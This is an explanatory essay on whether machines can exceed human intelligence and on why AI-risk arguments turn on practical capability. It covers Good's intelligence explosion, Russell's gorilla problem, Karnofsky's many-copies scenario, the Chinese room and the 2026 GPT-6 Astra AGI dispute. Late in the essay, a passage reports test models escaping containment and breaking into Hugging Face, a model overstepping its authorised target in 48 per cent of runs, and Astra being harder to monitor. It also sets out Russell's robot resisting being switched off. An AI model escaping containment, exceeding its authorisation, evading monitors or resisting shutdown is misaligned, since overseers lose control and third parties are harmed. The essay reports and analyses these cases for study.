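# Whether Machines Can Exceed Human Intelligence, and Why Practical Capability Decides the Argument

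## The claim that people will always be ahead

People have asked whether a machine could become more intelligent than a human since about the time of the first electronic computers. Some answer that humans must always be ahead, however good machines become. This claim matters because many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a machine could outthink the people who built it. If no machine can, those warnings rest on a false premise.

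"Must" here means "are bound to", not "ought to". Someone who thinks that people ought to stay ahead of machines is recommending a policy, perhaps a ban on certain research, that would be unnecessary if people were bound to stay ahead.

The claim is about intelligence in general rather than single skills. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago, and *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, a Caltech guide for general readers, includes in its timeline the 2016 match in which AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol four games to one. Nobody in the dispute denies such results, but defenders of the human lead have in mind something closer to a definition that Caltech describes as common, which is the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. By this definition, a person's ability to play Go badly, cook dinner and find the way home along an unfamiliar trail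 counts for more than AlphaGo's skill at one game.

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, though definitions vary and some writers require more. A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best people in virtually every cognitive field. A machine that matched people at everything and surpassed them at nothing would be an AGI but not a superintelligence, and people would no longer be ahead of it.

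### Turing, Good and the origin of the dispute

In about 1951 the English mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service radio programme produced in Manchester. Turing, who had proposed a conversational test for machine thinking the year before, expected machines to outstrip human powers. A panel discussed each week's talk, and one of the regular panellists was the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He later gave the name "tacit knowledge" to what people know but cannot put into words, an idea that sceptics about AI still build on.

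Yorick Wilks, in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), quotes another remark of Turing's from the same year, that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do ..." Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled. The remark is conditional, and by 1952 Turing had moved his target for a thinking machine to at least a hundred years away.

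In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He gave the best-known version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was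 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This argument depends mostly on its definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines, and few critics would dispute that step. But the argument doesn't show that such a machine can exist. On that point Good offered a forecast, included in a collection of quotations from the essay, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did. He also granted that people had the advantage in imagination, while machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation. His missed date counts against his forecasting but doesn't settle whether anyone could build the machine later, which defenders of a permanent human lead have to dispute.

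People who deny that machines will exceed human intelligence do so in different ways. In 2020 Elon Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reported a flat denial that this would happen: "not by 2025, not ever". Waiting until the end of 2025 would test the first claim but could never confirm the second. Many people who make neither claim still believe that humans will keep the upper hand, because humans will be the ones using the machines.

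### No machine can ever exceed human intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the impossibility claim most plainly in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the book that the university was announcing. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that an AI able to equal or exceed human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline, they hold that the human brain is a complex system of a kind that mathematics cannot model well enough for anyone to engineer its equal. The computer scientist Peter J. Denning reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in his book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026), he argues that tacit knowledge cannot be encoded in any form a computer could process, so software can never acquire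 it.

If the impossibility claim is true, no machine of any design will ever be superintelligent, and Good's intelligence explosion will never start. Landgrebe and Smith claim more than this conclusion requires. They deny that a machine could even equal human intelligence, so a machine that only matched it would refute their claim.

The claim that people will always be ahead covers every possible machine, so a single counterexample would refute it. A sound argument that such a machine could exist and would surpass people is enough, even if the machine is never built or is far too expensive to build. Defending the claim requires a reason that applies to all possible machines. A list of what present systems do badly doesn't provide one, because systems built on other principles may not share those weaknesses.

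*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022), a draft of the "yes" side of a debate book, considers whether anyone has found such a reason. William J. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is also at Buffalo, treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems. The standard example is the halting problem, where mathematicians accept a proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No argument that part of human cognition is uncomputable is as widely accepted.

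Rapaport concludes from this only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail, not that it will succeed. This leaves the impossibility claim unproven but not refuted. Because he sets physical limits aside, a defender of the claim could object that a machine might be impossible for physical reasons even if every part of cognition were computable. Still, he is right that the burden of proof lies with those who say AI can never succeed.

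### No machine will do so this century

Rapaport quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who saw no obstacle in principle to human-level AI and thought the real question was whether it was likely in practice. A person can agree with her on the principle and still expect no human-level AI before the end of 2100. Douglas Hofstadter, also a cognitive scientist, once took roughly this position. In a remark that predates LLMs, quoted in LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, he accepted that it was possible, saying it "might happen someday", but doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries.

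According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2012 that believing in AGI within less than a century takes something like religious faith. A century from 2012 ends in 2112, so their argument covers the rest of this century. But calling a belief a matter of faith means denying that there is good evidence for it. The belief might still be true, and a person who accepts their criticism should perhaps suspend judgement rather than predict that people will stay ahead until 2100.

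Others reason from the pace of related technologies. Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving car project, estimated that driverless cars would spread over 30 to 50 years, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks used this estimate as a reality check on hopes for AGI. The comparison is a fair warning against enthusiasm, but it only loosely fits the claim that people will stay ahead this century. The spread of driverless cars depends on costs, regulation and public patience as well as on how well the software drives. A single laboratory machine that exceeded human intelligence before 2101 would disprove the claim, even if it never went on sale.

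Refuting the claim that people will stay ahead through this century requires an actual machine, not just a possible one, so the claim is harder to overturn by argument than the claim that such machines are impossible. It could also come true for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Money might run out, and Rapaport, borrowing from the philosopher David Chalmers, lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as other things that could stop the work. If governments banned such machines and the ban held until 2100, people would have stayed ahead because somebody took the warnings seriously, and it would be odd to cite that outcome as a reason to ignore them.

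Even if true, the claim about this century rules out less than the impossibility claim, because it leaves the danger to people born later. Largely for this reason, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that argues against the sceptics, treat "too far off" and "impossible" as separate objections. They reply to "too far off" that reliable safety methods might take even longer to develop than the machines themselves. This assumes that useful safety work can begin before anyone knows what the machines will look like. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom they quote, doubts that it can, and compares it to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. If Littman is right, a long delay weakens the case for acting now but doesn't make the eventual machine any safer.

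### People will keep the lead because they use the machines

Someone can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that machines will overtake people. On this view, a machine may beat any unaided person at any task, but people will have the machine too, and a person with a machine will do better than the machine alone. Cranes, for example, can lift more than any weightlifter, but nobody concludes that they have overtaken humanity, because a person operates them.

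An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against AGI by 2043 comes close to this position. It predicts that modern AI will revive the "Man-Computer Symbiosis" of the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, in which people and computers work as partners, rather than produce an independent artificial mind. But the essay makes this prediction for the immediate future, and a partnership that serves people well for some decades could still end. It supports a permanent human lead only if one also assumes that the human partner will always contribute something.

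One way to defend the claim that people will always be ahead is to compare machines with groups of people instead of individuals. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) presents human intelligence as collective: scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language that others made, and groups can outperform their most able members. If that is right, surpassing one person is not the same as surpassing what people do together, with their institutions and tools. This is a problem for anyone who measures AI against one person taking an exam. But the article also assumes that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That depends on how the software is built and used, which developers can change. If machines can also work in groups, those groups might surpass groups of people.

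If true, this view would rule out a world in which machines surpass humanity while people still control them. It would not rule out superintelligence, so a superintelligent machine would not by itself refute it. Evidence against it would have to show that machines do as well alone as with human partners across a broad range of important work, so that the partner adds nothing or gets in the way. Alternatively, it would have to show that some machine is no longer anybody's tool, in which case its abilities would no longer add to those of the people around it.

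If the impossibility claim is true, so are the other two: no machine will surpass people by 2100, and people equipped with machines will lead. Neither of those two implies the impossibility claim. If 2100 passed without a superior machine, the impossibility claim would still be unproven. Someone who starts from "never" but, when questioned, defends "not for a long time" or "not while we hold the controls" has therefore moved to a different claim, with different evidence for and against it.

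Even if people always stay more intelligent than machines, machines could still do them serious harm. Denning thinks human-level AI may never be achieved, but he expects networks of automated agents to develop a machine intelligence that stays below the human level and is "still quite capable of creating severe problems for humans". He ranks this threat above a takeover by superintelligent machines.

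## Why the argument about danger depends on what machines can do

Denning's worry about machines that stay below the human level is unusual. Most warnings about advanced AI concern machines that surpass people, and most of those warnings share an argument with five steps:

1. People have more control over the future than any other species has, because they are more intelligent.
2. A machine could be more intelligent than people.
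3. The aims of such a machine could conflict with people's aims.
4. When two parties' aims conflict, the more intelligent party usually gets its way.
5. So if people build such a machine and its aims conflict with theirs, they may not get their way.

The argument about danger is just as strong without the word "intelligent", though much of the criticism is about that word. The philosophers John Searle and Edward Feser, for example, deny that running a program could ever amount to understanding.

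People control as much as they do because they plan years ahead, invent tools, persuade one another and coordinate in groups of millions. These abilities explain human dominance at least as well as "intelligence" does, and perhaps better, since an unarmed person alone with a leopard has little power over it, however clever the person is. Step 2 then becomes the claim that a machine could plan, invent, persuade and coordinate better than people can. That claim may be false, but anyone who denies it has to name something in planning or persuasion that machines will never do well, and it isn't enough to say that the machine won't really be thinking.

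Step 3 doesn't mention intelligence, and "aims" needn't imply a mind. For this argument, a system has an aim if it keeps steering towards some result and changes its methods when something gets in the way. A chess program aims to win in this sense because it finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first. We can say this without assuming that it wants to win. In step 4, the party that plans, invents, persuades and coordinates better usually gets its way, although luck or a large head start can also decide a conflict. The conclusion follows as before.

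The argument about danger depends on practical capability, meaning how well a system does tasks, including unfamiliar ones, regardless of what goes on inside it. If real understanding helps a system plan or persuade, a machine without it will do those things worse, and performance tests should reveal the weakness. If understanding doesn't help, its absence doesn't make the machine safer. Whether a machine has an inner life still matters for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat it.

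### Russell's gorillas

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a well-known illustration of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have only the future that people allow them. Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

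The comparison with gorillas is most useful for showing two things. A machine could harm people without hating them, just as most of the people who cleared the gorillas' forests for farms and mines had nothing against gorillas. Physical strength also doesn't necessarily protect the weaker planner, since gorillas are far stronger than any person and this has helped them very little.

The comparison with gorillas is a weaker guide to what will happen with machines. Gorillas did not design humans, whereas developers design AI and can try to choose its goals, test it in confinement first and keep a way to turn it off. Russell relies on this difference himself, since much of his book proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Humans also inherited hunger, rivalry and concern for their own children from natural selection, and a machine need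 not have any equivalent. Finally, the gorillas' fate is a single case, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the less capable party loses.

The history also suggests that bigger brains alone did not endanger gorillas. People have had brains of roughly the present size for a few hundred thousand years, but gorillas came close to extinction only in about the last century. Guns, farming, trade and a much larger human population made the difference, rather than a sudden improvement in individual minds. This fits the version of the argument based on capability. People endangered gorillas through everything they could do together with the knowledge they had accumulated, and developers train LLMs on a large part of that knowledge from the start.

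### From "can machines think?" to three tiers of evidence

Judging machines by what they do is an old idea. Turing opened his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, with the question "Can machines think?" and soon put it aside as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He answered that if a machine could play the game well, this objection need not trouble anyone.

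In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Turing saw that "intelligent" had no clear meaning and defined a machine as intelligent if it passed the test. Many people read Turing this way, but he did not go that far. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title. Turing replaced one question with another and left people free to use the old word as they liked.

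The exchange is more useful to the argument about danger than the game itself, because a machine can pass for a person in conversation without being able to run a company or design a weapon. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they identified real humans as human. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the result barely made the news.

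In a 1984 address, *The Threats to Computing Science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Most English speakers would say that submarines don't swim, because swimming involves moving a body through water in a certain way. But a hostile submarine outside a port is a threat whether or not the word applies. Dijkstra himself was objecting to talk of computers in human terms, rather than warning about dangerous machines. He aimed the remark partly at Turing, whom he blamed for looking for criteria of machine thinking.

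*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) is the most prominent recent attempt to settle the matter by behaviour. It defines general intelligence in the usual sense, as matching humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. No single test is decisive on this view, but evidence accumulates.

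The four academics sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in the University of California's article about their commentary. The lowest, the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The academics argue that the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels, and that this is enough for general intelligence, because few humans ever reach the third and nobody denies that the rest are generally intelligent.

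Even if Chen and his co-authors are right, the danger argument doesn't yet apply to those models. It concerns a machine that does better than people, which is closer to the superhuman level, and they don't claim that any model has reached that level. It wouldn't be reassuring if they were wrong, because a system might fall short of general intelligence by being unable to tie a shoelace or follow a film, and still be better than any person at finding weaknesses in banking software.

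The argument about danger also depends on independence, which their question sets aside. They grant that present LLMs do not form goals or begin work unprompted, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require this. The Oracle of Delphi, they say, would have counted as intelligent if it had always answered correctly, even though it only spoke when asked. That is reasonable as a point about the word "intelligent", but an oracle that waits for questions and a system that works unsupervised for a week create different risks, however intelligent each is. An assessment of danger therefore has to count independent action among a machine's capabilities. David Danks, one of the four, makes a similar point when he tells Johnson that AI systems can now affect the world dramatically without a human in between.

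Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet when critics say that humans also control bodies, the commentary's answer is that demanding a body shows a bias towards humans. His complaint is fair, and it shows how much of the argument depends on where to draw the boundary of a concept. A person worried about danger can ask a more definite question about which physical tasks a machine would need done and whether it could pay or persuade people to do them. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, also objects to the question more than to the argument.

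### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question came up again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He gave them little guidance. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

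Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less hesitant. "AGI has arrived," he wrote in a message reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. The message also mentioned the 400,000 Nvidia processors coming online next. Huang had said much the same earlier in the year, but under a far weaker definition, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

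According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions anyway. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to settle the question. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It therefore compares Astra's record with many tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's game to a set of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

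With a list like that, whether AGI has arrived depends on which test one prefers. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it arrived several years ago by some older definitions and is still missing by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accepts the earlier date because the first LLMs could already do an open-ended range of things, though badly. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first.

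Whether people call Astra AGI doesn't change what it can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its actions) and 99.9 per cent with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Brockman and Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the benchmark, could agree on every score and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Kamradt called it "the best model we've ever tested" and also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

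Some of the quarrel was about more than the meaning of "AGI". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was probably a genuine advance and said that the key question was how robust its new abilities were. Further tests of its capability might answer that question, but agreeing on a definition would not.

OpenAI decided how much of Astra to release based on what the model could do, without having to decide whether it was intelligent. The company's safety rules include a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In Fried's summary, a model reaches this threshold when it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra testing once it decided that the model might reach the threshold, then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities.

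The term "AGI" does have consequences when contracts use it. Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of experts was to check any announcement that it had. Brockman said that by the time of the Astra launch, the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Such clauses can make a definition worth billions of dollars, but they don't affect how dangerous a machine is.

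### The look-up table

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block objected to judging machines by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine built to pass Turing's test in a conversation of fixed length, say an hour. Only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into an hour. Block's programmers write a sensible reply for every point in each of them, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that the machine would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence of its own, because it would only be finding entries in a table.

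Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised this objection to Chen and his co-authors in the comments at Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, but only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a machine intelligent on the basis of its performance alone, and he said no. He added that what people know about a thing's origin should affect what they infer from its appearance. Shoppers are right to assume at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, he argued, but not if they know that many people have been making imitations.

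The objection that a machine could produce the right output without understanding anything is hard to answer if we define intelligence by output. But it doesn't weaken the argument about danger, which depends on what machines can do. Imagine a table that listed the best move for every situation a general could face. An army that followed it would win its battles even though the table understood nothing.

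No such table can exist. An hour of typing at five characters a second comes to 18,000 characters, and an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10^26,600 strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is too big to build but considers this irrelevant, which is fair when the point is conceptual. But a machine has to be built before it can endanger anyone, and people can build only partial tables.

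A student who has memorised last year's exam answers scores full marks on those questions and fails on the first new one. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way when a model's training data contains the benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their response to the *Nature* commentary. They say that good performance on individual, often well-known tasks isn't evidence of flexible competence on new ones.

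Practical capability has to include performance on tasks that are new to the system, and nobody can observe all of that performance. People have to infer it from a sample, and Maudlin is right that the inside of the machine matters for that inference. An engineer who knew that a program looked up stored answers would expect it to fail on questions whose answers weren't stored, however well it had done so far.

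François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC benchmark, built this requirement into a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or write it into the program by hand. What he wanted to measure was how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and probabilities, his formula is

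intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't already supply. It is zero if the test only repeats the training and approaches one if almost everything about the test is new. Suppose two programs start with negligible priors and become equally good at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. If each round carries the same amount of information, the first scores 100 times higher. Block's table scores zero however well it talks, because its makers covered every case in advance and it has nothing left to generalise.

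Chollet's measure deals with the problem of the look-up table, but the argument about danger doesn't need all of it. Chen and his co-authors point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. The same is true of dangerous skills. A machine that can break into computers is no less dangerous to their owners because it had to read millions of programs to learn how.

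Slow learning is still a weakness in a conflict that keeps changing, because an opponent can invent a new defence and leave the machine no time to learn from another million examples. A machine that learned much more slowly than people would lose some of the conflicts that step 4 describes, even if it began with more skill. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this by putting a system into a game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. But its games are small, closed worlds that behave the same way every time, and its organisers warn that a high score doesn't show how a system would cope in the open-ended real world.

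### Whether machines need to be better than people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that machines might be dangerous even if they only match human intelligence and never exceed it. He reasoned that anyone who can train one human-level system can then run a great many copies of it.

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a year. When training ends, the same computers can be used to run copies. Karnofsky estimated that the computing power needed to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

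A calculation with round numbers gives a figure of about the size Karnofsky reached. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, and 10^30 operations would run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky put his total at more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the United States armed forces, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He argued that if the copies shared an aim that conflicted with people's, they could earn money, recruit human allies and pay for more computers, and that none would need to be cleverer than a capable person.

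This changes step 2 of the danger argument. A machine now only has to plan, invent, persuade and coordinate about as well as people do, rather than better, provided that its copies are numerous, fast or well coordinated enough to make up the difference. *The Conversation*'s point that human intelligence is collective doesn't weaken the argument much, because hundreds of millions of copies could form a collective too.

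The total depends heavily on its inputs. If a copy needed 100 times as much computation to work at a human level, perhaps because it had to reason at length before each decision, the same computers would run about three million copies instead of 300 million. That is still a large workforce, but a government could hope to match it. Copies of one system also share its blind spots, so they may all make the same error, and a million copies of an average physicist might never have the idea that one exceptional physicist has. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do on his own, but does the work faster. Karnofsky's argument relies on speed and numbers, so it can hold without that spark unless the outcome of the conflict depends on a discovery that only an exceptional mind would make.

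It also assumes that people let the copies run. Whoever owns the computers can switch them off, at least until the copies control computers of their own, so the early stages would depend on whether anyone noticed a problem. The argument shows only that human-level machines could be enough for a serious threat. It fails if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine can even equal human intelligence, but it still applies if machines reach the human level and never pass it.

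### Why capability is not enough

Under this argument, a very capable machine would be no danger if its aims never conflicted with people's. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks those who warn about AI pass over the question of aims too quickly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he accuses them of confusing intelligence with motivation: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, humans happen to combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because they evolved through competition. Engineers design machines for particular purposes, and he sees no reason why a machine should acquire an urge to rule that nobody gave it.

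Most people who worry about AI accept that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, and that a capable machine will pursue whatever aims its training has given it. Many of those aims would lead to the same intermediate steps. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose, so a machine could come into conflict with people over them even if it had no desire for power.

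Pinker finds such stories incoherent. He says a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand that nobody wanted coffee fetched that way, and that engineers would test it before trusting it with anything important. The first argument isn't convincing, because a machine may know what people want and still not act on it, just as a con artist knows what the victim wants.

The second half depends on how good the tests are, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. According to the company's results, reported by the Tribune, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went beyond its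 authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

Sol's result supports Russell, since a model that showed no sign of seeking dominance overstepped its limits just by trying to finish a task. Astra's result only weakly supports Pinker's confidence in engineers, because it comes from one test that the developer designed and ran. According to Fried, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. If it is harder to see what a model is doing, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

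Pinker's distinction also doesn't rule out danger from the people who use machines. A machine with no ambitions of its own can still serve an owner whose aims conflict with everyone else's. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous in the hands of a thief or a hostile government even if it does only what its user asks.

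## The position that machines have no real understanding

In 1949 the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody should agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing quoted him the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. ChatGPT now writes sonnets on demand, as Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) points out, but few people think it does so because of anything it feels. Anyone who agrees with Jefferson can therefore still say that machines only imitate intelligence.

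Some people who hold this view accept that a machine without understanding might do everything a person does, but deny that it would be intelligent. That doesn't affect the argument about danger. Others say that a machine without understanding will fail at particular tasks, which people can test.

### The Chinese room

John Searle gave the best-known argument that imitation isn't enough in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to programs by the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions, and some researchers took this to show that the programs understood the stories.

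Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him Chinese writing, first some general information about restaurants, then a story, then questions about the story. To him these are only shapes, and he follows a rule book written in English to choose which shapes to send back. Searle supposes the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

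He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the same people pass him a story in English, he answers equally well, but this time he knows what the story is about. From outside, the two performances look alike. A computer running the program does only what Searle did with the Chinese, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. He later put the argument more formally:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they handle symbols by their shape (syntax).
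2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support the third premise, and most critics argue that it fails to do so. The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that this leads readers to imagine a rule book that is far too simple. One that let him pass for a native speaker would be unimaginably complex, and a man who had absorbed it might have something like a second mind running inside his own, without being aware of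 it.

Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the robot's cameras would only pass more symbols into the room. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine, but he denied that a machine could think solely because it ran the right program. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

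Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, and this is the important step for the argument about danger. He has to grant it, because if the man in the room gave worse answers than a native speaker, the experiment would show only that the rule book was poor. If the people outside asked for a plan to take over a company, the plan would be as good as a fluent human expert's, provided the rules covered business as well as they covered the stories in Searle's experiment.

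Searle also said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood. But some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated mathematician's proof is a proof, and a password that a simulated burglar guesses correctly will open the account. Planning, persuasion and invention also produce real results, which other people or machines can use without knowing how they were reached.

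Searle thought his argument reduced the danger. Reviewing a book on superintelligence in *The New York Review of Books* in 2014, he wrote that computers would not set out on their own to destroy people, because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations, though he accepted that somebody could program robots to kill. His conclusion follows only if a machine needs desires in the full human sense to work against people, and a chess program works against its opponent without them. The models that broke into Hugging Face caused the same trouble whether or not they had motives.

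### Gold, pyrite and known mechanisms

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) applies Searle's distinction to the *Nature* commentary by Chen et al. He objects that their definition of general intelligence refers to cognitive tasks without explaining what "cognitive" means. If it means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular.

Feser's second and more important complaint is that a definition of intelligence that a simulation could satisfy can't show that a machine is more than a simulation. Suppose a miner defines gold as a yellow, metallic substance and digs up something that fits. He may have found gold, but he hasn't shown it, because pyrite fits the definition too. Feser also argues that skill at mathematics or language results from intelligence but isn't what intelligence consists of, just as water's clarity and liquidity result from its chemistry.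 He thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

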